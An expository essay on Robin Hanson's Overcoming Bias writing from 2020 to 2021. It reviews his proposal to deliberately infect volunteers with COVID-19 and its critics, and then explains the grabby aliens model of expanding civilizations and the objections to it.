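# Overcoming Bias from 2020 to 2021: COVID variolation and the grabby aliens model

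## Overcoming Bias in 2020 and the proposal to infect volunteers with COVID-19

Overcoming Bias is the blog of Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson worked at Lockheed and NASA, according to Palladium's *Digital Salon with Robin Hanson* (2020), and earned a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. The blog began in 2006 as a group project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote there until 2009, and his essays became the first content of the forum LessWrong. In 2008 he and Hanson debated on the blog how suddenly AI might overtake humans. Many people who worry about AI have read the blog ever since.

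Hanson also coined the term Great Filter for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter ends up as a civilization spreading visibly through space. We see no such civilizations, so something must stop nearly every candidate from becoming one. Nobody knows how much of the filter humanity has already passed. Hanson returned to the question in December 2020 with a statistical model of expanding alien civilizations. For much of spring 2020, he wrote about the coronavirus, and in particular about an unpopular proposal to infect volunteers on purpose.

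### The argument from timing

The proposal first appeared in the Overcoming Bias post *Consider Controlled Infection* in mid-February 2020, no later than the 17th. Hanson compared it to the controlled burns that prevent larger fires, and to parents in big families who let all the children catch an illness at once. There were 1,384 known deaths, and the number had been doubling about every six days. Four months at that rate would mean twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, and the virus would reach nearly everyone in the world. Estimates for a vaccine started at 18 months, so Hanson reasoned that the virus would reach most people first unless its growth slowed more than fourfold.

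If nearly everyone is going to catch the virus, planners can still influence when. Hanson feared that if everyone fell ill in the same few weeks, hospitals would run out of room and so many workers would stay at home that essential services might collapse. He proposed deliberate exposure, which meant infecting chosen people at a chosen time and in isolation. Doctors and other critical workers would be infected early, a small fraction at a time. Organisers might pay the participants, and whole city blocks might vote on whether to go first. Even two months of immunity would let planners spread out the cases. Hanson wanted the authorities to work out when they might need such a plan, but he did not ask anyone to start.

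The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heterodoxy in an Emergency* describes the angry reactions that followed. But the same worry about hospital capacity soon made "flatten the curve" a slogan.

By mid-March Hanson had a spreadsheet model, and the economics site Econlib (2020) reproduced its results. The model splits the US population at age 40, gives the older half a death rate about 23 times that of the younger half, and assumes a quarantine with room for 10 million people. In the model, 14.3 million people die if no one is deliberately exposed. The toll falls to 11.2 million if people are exposed at random for 31 days, and to 8.1 million if only people under 40 are exposed, for 54 days. Hanson then weighted the deaths by years of life lost and reported 2.78 million "adjusted" deaths for the under-40 plan, only 20 percent of the baseline.

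A reader named Christophe Biocca noticed that the baseline had no such weighting. The plan cut deaths by 43 percent, and the rest of the drop came from counting them differently. Hanson first replied that an average population needs no adjustment, then found an error in the spreadsheet and posted a corrected version. Biocca set the number of deliberate infections in the new version to zero and still got "reductions" of 57 and 53 percent, so the adjusted figures are no evidence for the plan. This criticism does not apply to the plain count of deaths.

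Jonathan Monroe, another reader, questioned the model's assumption that the epidemic runs until so many people are immune that it dies out, which means every deliberate infection prevents a later accidental one. Taiwan, South Korea and most of China were containing the virus at the time, and Monroe pointed out that containment, where it worked, would leave a few thousand dead instead of 11 million. After altering the model, Monroe did find that deliberate exposure still helped if it began as late as 100,000 symptomatic cases. Hanson agreed that a late start could work, and said it would be easy to add a daily chance that a vaccine arrives. That addition doesn't answer Monroe's objection, because the places Monroe cited had contained the virus without a vaccine.

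### The argument from dose

In late March, Hanson announced on Overcoming Bias that he had found a much stronger reason to infect volunteers. A virus and the immune response to it compete to grow faster, and a larger starting dose gives the virus an advantage. It might therefore be worthwhile to infect people with a very small dose. A precedent was variolation, the old practice of giving people a low dose of live smallpox in the hope of mild illness and later immunity.

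Hanson found three sets of figures that linked the size of the first dose to human deaths. Variolation reportedly cut the death rate from smallpox from 30 percent to 1 or 2 percent or, by another account, from one in five or six to one in fifty. Among 126 African children with measles, the first child in a family to fall ill had a death rate 14 times lower than siblings who then caught it at home, presumably in larger doses. In a Hong Kong high-rise where one resident gave many others SARS, neighbours who lived closer died at three times the rate of those further away. Hanson treated the measles and SARS figures as lower bounds, because a deliberate dose could be smaller than any that people receive by accident. He thought a 3- to 30-fold reduction in the death rate was plausible for COVID-19.

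This evidence is weak support for such a broad claim. The doses in the measles and SARS cases are guesses based on who lived near whom. Readers of the post objected that the measles result might come from antibodies that infants get from their mothers, and that variolation may have worked because much of the smallpox virus was already dead or because it came from a milder strain. If either explanation of variolation is right, the smallpox figure, the largest of the three, is little evidence about the effect of dose.

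Sarah Constantin, who reviewed the research on the blog srconstantin, was somewhat more favourable. Hospital workers who caught SARS while wearing masks were more likely to have no symptoms. One study of 76 Chinese COVID-19 patients found more virus in the severe cases, but a smaller study found no significant link, and a weak immune system can itself cause a high viral load. Constantin judged the evidence sparse but consistent with Hanson's idea. Her main worry was that nobody knew whether a dose small enough to be safe would be large enough to make a person immune. As late as September, Axios' *Viral load is a puzzle in COVID-19* (2020) still listed the effect of dose on severity as an open question.

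### Hero Hotels and the simulations

At the end of March Hanson joined the two arguments in one essay, *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X*. He offered variolation as a Plan B, for use if testing and tracing failed and no vaccine came. Young and healthy volunteers would check into a "Hero Hotel", with friends or family if they liked. They would stay alone for a short time to confirm that they were infected. They could then mix with one another, but could not leave until tests showed they had recovered. They would have a room, food, an internet connection and medical care. Some might pay for their stay and others might receive a bonus, with larger bonuses for medical workers. Hanson wrote that the scheme needed no government money, only the kind of legal permission that vaccine trials sometimes get.

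He also used the dose argument against lockdowns, saying that people confined to their homes tend to catch the virus in large doses from close contacts, so a lockdown that failed to stop the epidemic could raise the death rate.

Hanson argued that the hotels would save lives even if dose made no difference, and cited three independent simulations. In one of them, where the old and sick get the places in isolation and only the young and healthy can volunteer for infection, the population loses 40 percent fewer years of life. Each volunteer accepts an extra 0.20 percent chance of death and spares someone else a 6.5 percent chance, which is about 32 times as large.

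The argument assumes that the epidemic stops only when a fixed number of people have become immune. A volunteer who catches the virus in isolation counts toward that number without passing the virus on, so one fewer person, on average older and frailer, has to be infected. The volunteer is also ill outside the peak, when a hospital bed is free. This reasoning holds whatever the dose, but only if the number is fixed. The 40 percent figure is also weak because Hanson compared the plan with a world that has no deliberate infection and assigns isolation at random. Some of the gain must come from isolating the old and the sick, which a government could do without infecting anyone.

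Suppose a small dose makes a deliberate infection *k* times less deadly than an accidental one, and a volunteer would otherwise have a chance *p* of catching the virus. Volunteering lowers the volunteer's risk of death only if *k* times *p* is greater than 1. At a factor of 3, the bottom of Hanson's range, the chance of catching the virus must be above one in three. At a factor of 30, it only has to be above one in thirty. With no dose effect, volunteering at best leaves the volunteer's risk unchanged, and only other people benefit.

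### Mowshowitz, Cochran and Cowen

On 29 March Hanson debated the plan live online with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the dose effect was almost certainly real but smaller than claimed, because many natural doses are already low. Excluding children, who seldom become seriously ill, the average American household has about two people, so perhaps half of all infections come from outside the home. Using the measles figure, if half the patients run a low risk and the other half run 14 times that risk, the average is 7.5 times the low risk. Switching everyone to low doses would then cut the risk by a factor of 7.5, rather than the 14 Hanson had counted. Mowshowitz put the reduction at a factor of between 1.5 and 10. Hanson answered that a factor of seven was still huge. The discount also doesn't apply to the smallpox comparison, which already compared deliberate doses with the ordinary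 mix of natural ones.

Mowshowitz also thought it was too late to soften the first peak. New York had already reached it, and most other places seemed a few weeks behind. Tests were scarce, permission was lacking, and overwhelmed hospitals might multiply deaths by about five, which would cancel the gain. Hanson replied that lockdowns might stretch the epidemic over many months, which would leave plenty of time. Mowshowitz agreed that deliberate infection might make sense in that case, once tests and other resources had caught up. Hanson also argued that even at the peak, a threefold effect would mean one sick patient instead of three. Mowshowitz replied, in effect, that this was true only if those three would otherwise have fallen ill. If the peak lasts a month, a person who stays at home for that month may never catch the virus. The two agreed that researchers should run the experiments.

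Hanson held a second debate, with the anthropologist Gregory Cochran, and reported afterwards that he considered their disagreements minor.

Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, opposed the proposal. In Marginal Revolution's *Why I do not favor variolation for Covid-19* (2020), he listed eight worries, most of them about institutions. He argued that medical staff were too scarce to oversee more than a few volunteers, and that no one had a place to hold contagious people or the legal authority to keep them there. Even the National Basketball Association, which had doctors, tests and a lot of money at stake, was not opening a Hero Hotel for its players. Cowen added that if the aim was to infect the young first, the police could simply ignore soccer games in the park, though he thought that was a bad idea too.

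Hanson responded to Cowen's points in the Overcoming Bias post *Reply to Cowen On Variolation*. He argued that if low doses cut severe illness fivefold, one severely ill patient now replaces five over the course of the pandemic. Any policy that isolates contagious people has to keep them from leaving, and he thought deliberate exposure made this easier because the organisers know who is contagious and those people have agreed to stay. He added that the basketball league lacked clear legal permission and greatly feared public opinion, and that soccer games don't control the dose or the spread.

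Hanson's answers on isolation and soccer are good, but his answer on staff is weaker than he made it sound. He called the saving immediate, yet the one patient needs a nurse this week, while the five would have needed nurses sometime in the following months, if at all.

Cowen's sixth worry seems to me the best of the eight. COVID-19 might do lasting damage, even in the young, and better treatments might arrive before a vaccine did, so there was value in being infected later. Hanson compared this worry to warning people against seat belts because car accidents cause injuries as well as deaths. But seat belts don't cause accidents, whereas variolation deliberately infects people, so the analogy works only for a volunteer who would have been infected anyway.

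### The ethics of asking for volunteers

Medical ethicists were already debating a similar idea to Hanson's, the human challenge trial, in which researchers infect healthy volunteers under medical supervision, usually to test a vaccine. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, an early defence of such trials, relies on informed consent and compares the volunteers to firefighters and living organ donors, who also take risks for strangers. Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, asked for systematic evaluation of the risks before anyone judged a particular trial. However, a challenge trial could produce knowledge that helps millions of people, while a Hero Hotel would mostly provide immunity to its guests.

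Streiffer, Killoren and Chappell (2021) gave the fullest philosophical defence of the hotels in *The Ethics of Deliberate Exposure to SARS‐CoV‐2 to Induce Immunity*. They imagined two countries. In one, a quarter of the population catches the virus by choice and another quarter by accident. In the other, half the population catches it by accident. They argued that even if equally many people die in both, the first country has done better because fewer people were harmed without agreeing to it.

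An obvious objection is that the first country kills some of its volunteers, while the second merely lets people die. Streiffer and colleagues replied that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, as in James Rachels's example of a man who lets his young cousin drown to gain an inheritance. They also argued that if a government counts as killing people when it relaxes restrictions knowing that deaths will follow, then both countries kill, and the first at least kills more people with their consent. They conceded that this second reply relies on a broad notion of killing.

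Like the spreadsheet's critics, Streiffer and colleagues recognised that some volunteers would have caught the virus anyway, while others would have escaped it. Infecting the second group adds to the total number of infections. Whether the plan saves lives depends on the relative size of the two groups and on how much safer deliberate infection is. The comparison of the two countries leaves out the added infections because it assumes that half the population is infected in both. They concluded only that early research into deliberate exposure would have been justified, and remained undecided about the programme itself.

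In *SARS-CoV-2 safer infection sites*, Hunt, Clark and colleagues (2020) made a narrower case, which was strongest for health workers afraid of carrying the virus home. They cited Hanson's modelling but declined to endorse mass infection. Their chief concern was coercion. If employers prefer immune staff, the people who can least afford to lose wages will feel the most pressure to get infected, so Hunt and colleagues would forbid employers to favour the immune. Hanson had suggested rewarding volunteers partly by certifying them as safe for work once they recovered, and such a ban would make that certificate much less valuable. Hunt and colleagues also addressed the objection that deliberate infection was outrageous when masks and contact tracing could control the virus. They replied that much of the United States had still not put those measures in place.

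### What happened afterwards

Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, about nine months after Hanson had written that one looked to be "years away". That lowers *p*, though not to zero, because a volunteer who would have stayed well until the vaccine came would have been infected for no benefit. By that December the virus had killed about 1.6 million people and was still killing thousands a day. The epidemic was long, as Hanson and Mowshowitz had both allowed it might be, which left time to act after the first peak. But New Zealand and Australia had nearly eliminated the virus, and the plan would have done almost nothing but harm there.

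Immunity to COVID-19 turned out to be real but incomplete. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) tried to reinfect 36 young adults who had already had COVID-19, using an early strain of the virus. They raised the dose through five levels and could not produce a sustained infection in anyone. Yet 14 of the 36 later caught the Omicron variant in ordinary life. Many of the volunteers had also been vaccinated, so it is hard to attribute their protection to infection alone. The February argument still holds up fairly well, since it needed only a few months of immunity, but the results contradict the idea that guests would be finished with the virus once they left a Hero Hotel.

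The most relevant experiment on dose is the first COVID-19 challenge trial. Its volunteers entered between March and July 2021 (*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*), a year after Hanson had asked for something similar and after the vaccines had arrived. Killingley, Mann and colleagues (2022) gave 36 people aged 18 to 29 the lowest dose that laboratory cultures can measure (*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*). Two turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. None had a serious adverse event, but 16 had mild to moderate symptoms and 15 had trouble with their sense of smell. Five reported such trouble six months later, which lends a little support to Cowen's worry about lasting damage.

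The volunteers' mild illness is weak evidence for Hanson's proposal, because healthy people in their twenties usually have mild illness whatever the dose, and the trial had no higher-dose group for comparison. The researchers had planned to raise the dose only if too few people became infected, and enough did. Even from this tiny dose, the virus grew to very high levels, and the amount of virus in a volunteer did not correlate with how ill that person felt, which does not fit easily with the picture of a race.

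Constantin's worry about doses too small to immunise also gained some support. Everyone with a sustained infection made antibodies. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* reports that some of the others had only a brief trace of the virus, with no symptoms and no antibodies. A volunteer who responded this way would leave the hotel no better protected than before.

Studies of natural infection can't show whether a smaller dose of virus causes a milder illness, because nobody knows how much virus the patients took in. Killingley and colleagues gave this as a main reason for running a challenge trial. Animal experiments could compare doses directly, but the ones Constantin had collected, on monkeys, ferrets, mice and other animals, tested only whether an earlier infection or a killed virus protects against a later infection.

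Hanson had hoped to settle the matter with about 1,000 volunteers, or at most a few thousand. His simulation's figure of 0.20 percent can serve as a rough risk of death for a young volunteer. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 people would have two deaths on average if dose makes no difference, and fewer than one if low doses cut deaths threefold. Even if dose did nothing, about one such trial in seven would have no deaths by chance. With 3,000 volunteers, the expected deaths would be six and two, a clearer difference but one that chance could still obscure. A trial of that size could have compared fevers and hospital admissions quite well, but the cut in deaths, which Hanson had put in his title, would have been much harder to detect if it were threefold.

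## How the grabby aliens model works

Hanson thought of the grabby aliens model on 16 December 2020. He calls a civilization grabby if it expands at a steady high speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and lasts until it meets another grabby civilization. He calls all other civilizations quiet, including humanity so far. Although nobody has seen a grabby civilization, Hanson thought a few facts about Earth and the night sky were enough to estimate how common they are, how fast they spread and when we might meet one.

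In *An Adventure*, Hanson (2021) recalled going into "manic mode" and giving up most other work. On 28 December he asked on Twitter for someone to program the simulations in return for co-authorship. He took on Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, all of whom he hardly knew. In January he caught COVID-19 while visiting Texas. The four posted a preprint, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (2021), in early February. *The Astrophysical Journal* published the final version on 30 November 2021 as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021).

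Much of the idea was older. S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, had been publishing similar models since *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). In Olson's models, ambitious civilizations start at rare, random points in space and time, and each spreads in a growing bubble. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, puts the distance to such bubbles at around a billion light years. Olson's *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) showed that we might see no civilization beyond the Milky Way even if they already filled a substantial part of the universe.

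Hanson learned of this work only after posting the preprint. He then "went looking for new things to say", he wrote in *Power Laws Approximate Appearance*, and the first revision was 85 percent longer. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that a reader named Daniel Varga had posted the basic idea in a comment on Aaronson's blog in 2008, which Aaronson had forgotten. Hanson's team added a simpler rule for when civilizations appear and used expanding aliens to explain why humanity appeared so soon.

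### Hard steps

The rule comes from a theory that Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter supposed that dead matter has to pass through a series of steps to become a civilization, such as the first simple life and then complex life. Each step has a constant chance of happening per year. A hard step would take, on average, far longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never get past it.

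Take one hard step with an average wait of 100 billion years, on a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion. The chance of success is about 5 in 100, or one in twenty. Now add a second step just as hard. Both have to happen, which gives one in 400, and they have to happen in the right order, which cuts the chance to one in 800. If the planet lasts twice as long, the chance roughly doubles for each step, so it rises fourfold overall. For n hard steps with average waits a₁ to aₙ, and a habitable time T, the same reasoning gives

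chance ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The chance that a planet produces advanced life grows as a power of the time available, and that power is the number of hard steps, n. Making the steps harder lowers the chance but doesn't change the power. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance, and one that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance, provided the result is still small. Easy steps and fixed delays use up some of the time. A step that either succeeds at once or fails for good lowers the chance without changing the power.

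Biologists have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953, and the timing of cancer has confirmed the power law. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in any particular cell. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer.

Carter's theory also offers a way to count the steps. On the few planets where all n hard steps succeed in time, they divide the habitable period into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, no matter how much the steps differ in difficulty. The last gap runs from the final step to the end of habitability.

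Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so if evolution here has passed e hard steps, each gap should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Hanson and colleagues estimate e by setting this average equal to each of two gaps in Earth's history. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives e = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear once Earth was habitable, which gives e = 12.5. The second estimate could be anywhere from 5.7 to 26 because the date of the first life is uncertain.

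Two gaps are too few to determine the number of hard steps. With six steps, a gap would last longer than 1.1 billion years about a quarter of the time and less than 0.4 billion years more than a third of the time, so neither of these gaps would be unusual. Three steps would also fit tolerably. With twelve, a final gap as long as Earth's would occur only about 6 or 7 percent of the time.

The team settled on a middle value of 6 for the power n in their model, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. This power need not equal the number of hard steps on Earth. Long delays in evolution would lower it, while hard steps that came before Earth, or that humanity must still pass before expanding into space, would raise it. The model also needs a power for galaxy-sized regions, which is usually higher than the power for one planet.

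### Why humanity looks early

The Sun will last about 10 billion years. About 95 percent of stars last longer, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If the planets of these longer-lived stars stay habitable, the power law makes advanced life far more likely to arise on them, so most of it should appear there in the far future. As Aaronson described the puzzle, life on Earth is near its end relative to the Sun's lifetime, but humanity is freakishly early relative to the lifetimes of all the stars.

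Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. They used these to calculate what share of all advanced life would have appeared by today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, if no civilization ever prevented another from appearing. They assumed that the formation of stars suitable for life peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang, and treated the longest time a planet can stay habitable as an unknown.

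If some planets can last more than a trillion years and small stars are as suitable as large ones, the share is below 1 percent for every power tested. Heavily favouring large stars makes little difference once the power exceeds 1.5. Strict limits on how long planets stay habitable raise the share more, but not by much. With a power of 6, the share is below 10.6 percent even if the limit is 10 billion years. With a power of 3 and a limit of 15 billion years, it is below 10 percent.

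The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that more than 99 percent of advanced life will appear after today unless the power is below 3 and no planet lasts 50 billion years. The figures for a ten-billion-year limit on planet lifetimes don't support that, since they allow about 10 percent to have appeared by now at a power of 6. Being in the first tenth is only mildly surprising. Humanity's early appearance is a serious puzzle only if long-lived planets can produce advanced life, which critics dispute, especially for planets around the small stars called red dwarfs.

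Grabby civilizations would resolve the puzzle by setting a deadline. If they fill the universe within the next several billion years, no advanced life will evolve independently after that, however long the stars last. Humanity's date is much less unusual among civilizations that arise before the deadline. Hanson's team preferred this explanation to the view that planets of small stars are barren, because the deadline applies to every kind of life. A planet unsuited to anything like Earth's history might still produce advanced life in another way, perhaps in an ocean covering its whole surface.

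### The assumptions and the three parameters

In the model, grabby civilizations appear at random places. The chance that one has appeared in a given region by time t after the Big Bang grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where k is a timescale, and stops growing once another grabby civilization arrives. Each civilization spreads in all directions at the same speed, s. The space it takes looks different from then on and never becomes free again. The model does not specify what happens when two civilizations meet.

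Hanson and colleagues defended the assumption of steady expansion by noting that species and cultures on Earth tend to move into new territory when they can. Those that do leave more descendants, whatever their motives, and over a large enough area, local failures seldom stop the spread. This is an argument from analogy, and nothing on Earth has had to cross the gap between galaxies. Their fallback argument is better. Even if very few civilizations expand this way, those few would affect the universe far more than all the others.

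The three remaining numbers to estimate are the power n, the timescale k and the speed s. We can estimate n from Earth's history, s from the absence of visible aliens, and k from the current age of the universe.

To estimate the timescale from today's date, the team assumed that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that its place and time are not unusual among those where grabby civilizations begin. Today's date is then roughly a random draw from their starting dates. If they typically began 100 billion years after the Big Bang, a draw of 13.8 billion years would be very unusual. This constrains the timescale to within about a factor of two for powers of 3 or more.

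Hanson and colleagues argued that the model can use humanity's date even if humanity never becomes grabby. They gave the example of a traveller on an unknown planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 metres there, compared with half a metre on Earth. She can infer without jumping that the gravity is like that of Mars. The comparison makes the method look slightly stronger than it is, because the traveller knows how strong her legs are, while nobody knows whether humanity's descendants could cross the universe.

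The team admitted that the model is probably oversimplified, but considered its simplicity a virtue because they could estimate every parameter from data. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) similarly defends the simplicity of its own three-parameter model of alien expansion, arguing that each new parameter makes it harder to see what drives the results.

### Why the sky could look empty

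Aliens could already hold a large part of the universe without our seeing them, because their light may not have reached us yet. For example, say a grabby civilization begins a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the first light from the civilization's expansion reaches Earth after one billion years, and its frontier arrives after two billion.

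If a grabby civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, its light reaches Earth after one billion years and the civilization itself arrives after two. If it began less than a billion years ago, we can't see it yet. If it began more than two billion years ago, it is already here, and humanity didn't evolve on an untouched Earth. We can see it only if it began between one and two billion years ago.

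At a higher speed, the frontier follows more closely behind the light. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it arrives after about 1.11 billion years, so the period in which we could see the aliens coming shrinks from a billion years to about 110 million. At one-tenth of the speed of light, that period would be nine billion years. Many young civilizations should therefore be able to see slow aliens, but hardly any should see very fast ones. This is a selection effect, a bias in what observers can see caused by the conditions they need to exist.

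An empty sky is therefore evidence that aliens expand quickly. Hanson and colleagues counted how many of their simulated civilizations saw aliens when they began and how many saw none. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fitted our empty sky very badly. Rational Animations, a video channel that explained the model to a general audience, calculated that with a power of 8, an empty sky is about a hundred times less likely if aliens travel at 10 percent of the speed of light than at 70 percent.

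In the simulations, the alien regions that a civilization can see typically look much larger in the sky than the full Moon. In a January 2021 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson concluded that there was little point in building bigger telescopes to look for tiny, distant ones.

A reader of Hanson's announcement objected that the sky would also look empty if there were no grabby civilizations. The reader was right that the empty sky gives no reason to believe in them. We can only use it to infer how fast they must expand if they exist, and the argument that they exist has to rest on how early humans appeared. The speed estimate also assumes that we would recognise alien territory if we saw it. If the aliens' changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, they could be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might find long circular borders in the sky.

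### The simulation and its results

Each run of the simulation scatters up to 100 million possible starting points at random through a block of space. It draws their dates from the power law, so late dates are much more common than early ones. The program then goes through the points in date order and deletes any that an earlier civilization would already have reached. The remaining points are the grabby civilizations. The earliest get the largest territories, and later ones fill the gaps between them.

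Changing the speed only stretches or shrinks the distances between civilizations, and changing the timescale only rescales the whole pattern, so the team needed new runs only for new values of n. To match the results to today's date, they set the starting date of each civilization with an empty sky, like humanity's, to 13.8 billion years and adjusted all the other dates in proportion.

They also accounted for the expansion of space, which they approximated with another power law. The exponent that best fits the real expansion is about 0.9, but they mostly used two-thirds because it gives less extreme results. Using 0.9 would act like a higher n, which brings civilizations closer together and makes them meet sooner.

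The main estimate is that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The team's press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), gave round numbers of one grabby civilization per million galaxies and a meeting in about a billion years.

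The team counted every star cluster heavier than a million suns as a galaxy, so most of the galaxies in these figures are small. The average one has about a thousandth as many stars as the Milky Way. One civilization per million galaxies therefore means about one per thousand Milky Ways' worth of stars.

Hanson and colleagues gave detailed figures for two combinations of power and speed. The ranges below run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the simulated civilizations.

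| | Power 6, half the speed of light | Power 12, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.25 to 21.24 | 13.46 to 16.02 |
| Time from start to first meeting, in billions of years | 0.488 to 2.226 | 0.188 to 0.882 |
| Share of the universe still empty at the start | 32 to 83 percent | 29 to 81 percent |

The column for half the speed of light fits the headline claims less well than it might seem. More than three-quarters of the civilizations in it begin after today, so humanity still looks rather early, even among grabby civilizations. This is because the team set today's date using civilizations with an empty sky, which tend to be early. Early civilizations also find less of the universe taken, so the estimate of 40 to 50 percent, which is an average over all starting dates, is probably too high for humanity if aliens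 travel at only half the speed of light.

At that speed, over three-quarters of the simulated civilizations can already see aliens when they begin. For an empty sky like ours to be more likely than not, aliens must expand at about three-quarters of the speed of light or faster. The press release's phrase "over half the speed of light" is best read as a lower limit.

### Where the power law fits badly

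All these results depend on the rule that the chance of a new civilization grows as a power of time. The rule follows from Carter's theory for a single planet, but a galaxy contains planets of many ages and lifespans, and star formation eventually declines. In *Power Laws Approximate Appearance*, Hanson reported that a power law came within about 10 percent of a more realistic calculation for powers of 2 or more.

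The test in the published paper was less favourable. If about half of grabby civilizations appear before humanity, the power law is accurate to within a factor of two, on average, over most of the range the team tried, including powers of at least 3 where some planets stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. The fit is worse if humanity is one of the first, unless the power is at least 10, or is fairly high and some planets also stay habitable for a long time. In that case, most of the others would appear after the peak in habitable star formation, when the real rate of new civilizations may fall well below the power law. Hanson and colleagues warned that the late starting dates, long waits and large territories in their results are less trustworthy for this reason.

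The warning applies fairly strongly to the figures for half the speed of light, because an empty sky at that speed suggests that humanity is one of the earlier civilizations. Olson's *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) offers some reassurance. It used a different rough formula for when civilizations appear, and Olson found that substantial changes to that formula made little difference to the conclusions.

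## Objections to the grabby aliens model and Hanson's replies

Hanson and colleagues listed the results that depend on treating today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations begin. These results are mainly estimates of when civilizations start and how long they wait to see or meet one another. The case for believing in grabby civilizations at all also depends on comparing humanity's date with those of other civilizations, because humanity looks early only relative to civilizations that have not appeared yet.

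### Is humanity's date a random draw?

Philosophers use two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) treats you as a random member of the actual observers in some chosen class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) does the same but gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Suppose a coin toss creates one person if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails, and you are one of the people created. SSA leaves the chance of heads at one half, but SIA lowers it to 1 in 101.

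In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model to test how much its results depend on the choice of rule. He assigned starting probabilities to eight unknowns, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the speed of expansion and the share of civilizations that become grabby. He then updated on the facts that humanity is an advanced civilization, appeared about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of roughly 5.5 billion, and sees no grabby civilizations.

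Under SIA, Cook was almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the part of the universe we could still affect. This held whether his starting probabilities for how easily life arises were optimistic, middling or pessimistic. Under SSA, he was about 85 percent confident that there will be none. Hanson's team had implicitly used SSA, so Cook reported that he had failed to replicate their finding.

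The SSA result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Cook tuned the middling set to match earlier estimates of how common life is, which gave roughly even odds of fewer than one advanced civilization per observable universe. In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), Hanson complained that Cook's starting probabilities strongly favoured few hard steps and short-lived planets. Cook's median for the longest habitable period was about 10 billion years, while Hanson put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion years, he still found about a 60 percent probability of fewer than one grabby civilization per observable universe. Cook noted that anyone certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations even under SSA.

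Cook also argued that the team estimated the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that last about as long, but then called humanity early compared with civilizations on all planets. He imagined equal numbers of planets that last 5 billion and 100 billion years. With one hard step, about one civilization in 21 arises on a short-lived planet, compared with about one in 400 with two steps and one in 8,000 with three. Since we live on a short-lived planet, he argued, we should conclude that there were very few hard steps, which conflicts with the model's middle value of six.

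Hanson replied that this only restates the paper's argument. Without a deadline, one does have to assume few hard steps or short-lived planets. But if aliens fill the universe after 5 billion years, no new civilizations can arise after that on the long-lived planets in Cook's example. Half of all civilizations then arise on short-lived planets, no matter how many hard steps there are.

Cook answered that a realistic deadline would remove only part of long-lived planets' advantage. If planets have been habitable since the universe was 5 billion years old, and aliens fill it at 20 billion, a long-lived planet could have 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, that makes it 729 times as likely to produce one. Hanson and colleagues gave a similar warning in their 2021 paper. If planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years,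 less than a tenth of the advanced life that has appeared by now should have stars as young as the Sun, unless the power is about 4 or lower. They suggested that either the power is low or life began on an older planet and later reached Earth.

Hanson is right that Cook's main analysis gave little weight to cases where a deadline matters, but the deadline explains less than Hanson claimed. It can explain why humanity appeared at this date, but it does not explain very well why humanity appeared on such a young planet.

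A different objection came from a reviewer on the forum LessWrong, who could not see how anyone could reject the doomsday argument, as Hanson does, and still insist that humanity's early place among civilizations needs explaining. According to that argument, if humanity's descendants filled a million galaxies, nearly everyone who ever lives would live after us, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence to find ourselves among the first. Humanity will therefore, on this reasoning, probably never become so numerous.

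Barta (2023) developed the same point in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. If it is surprising that we don't live near a red dwarf, it should be at least as surprising that we aren't in a grabby civilization, since those would contain most observers. If we exclude grabby aliens from the reference class because we know we aren't grabby, we can also exclude observers near red dwarfs because we know we don't live near one, and then the original puzzle disappears. Barta also considered the possibility that grabby civilizations contain hardly any observers, perhaps because unconscious machines do the expanding, but found it unappealing.

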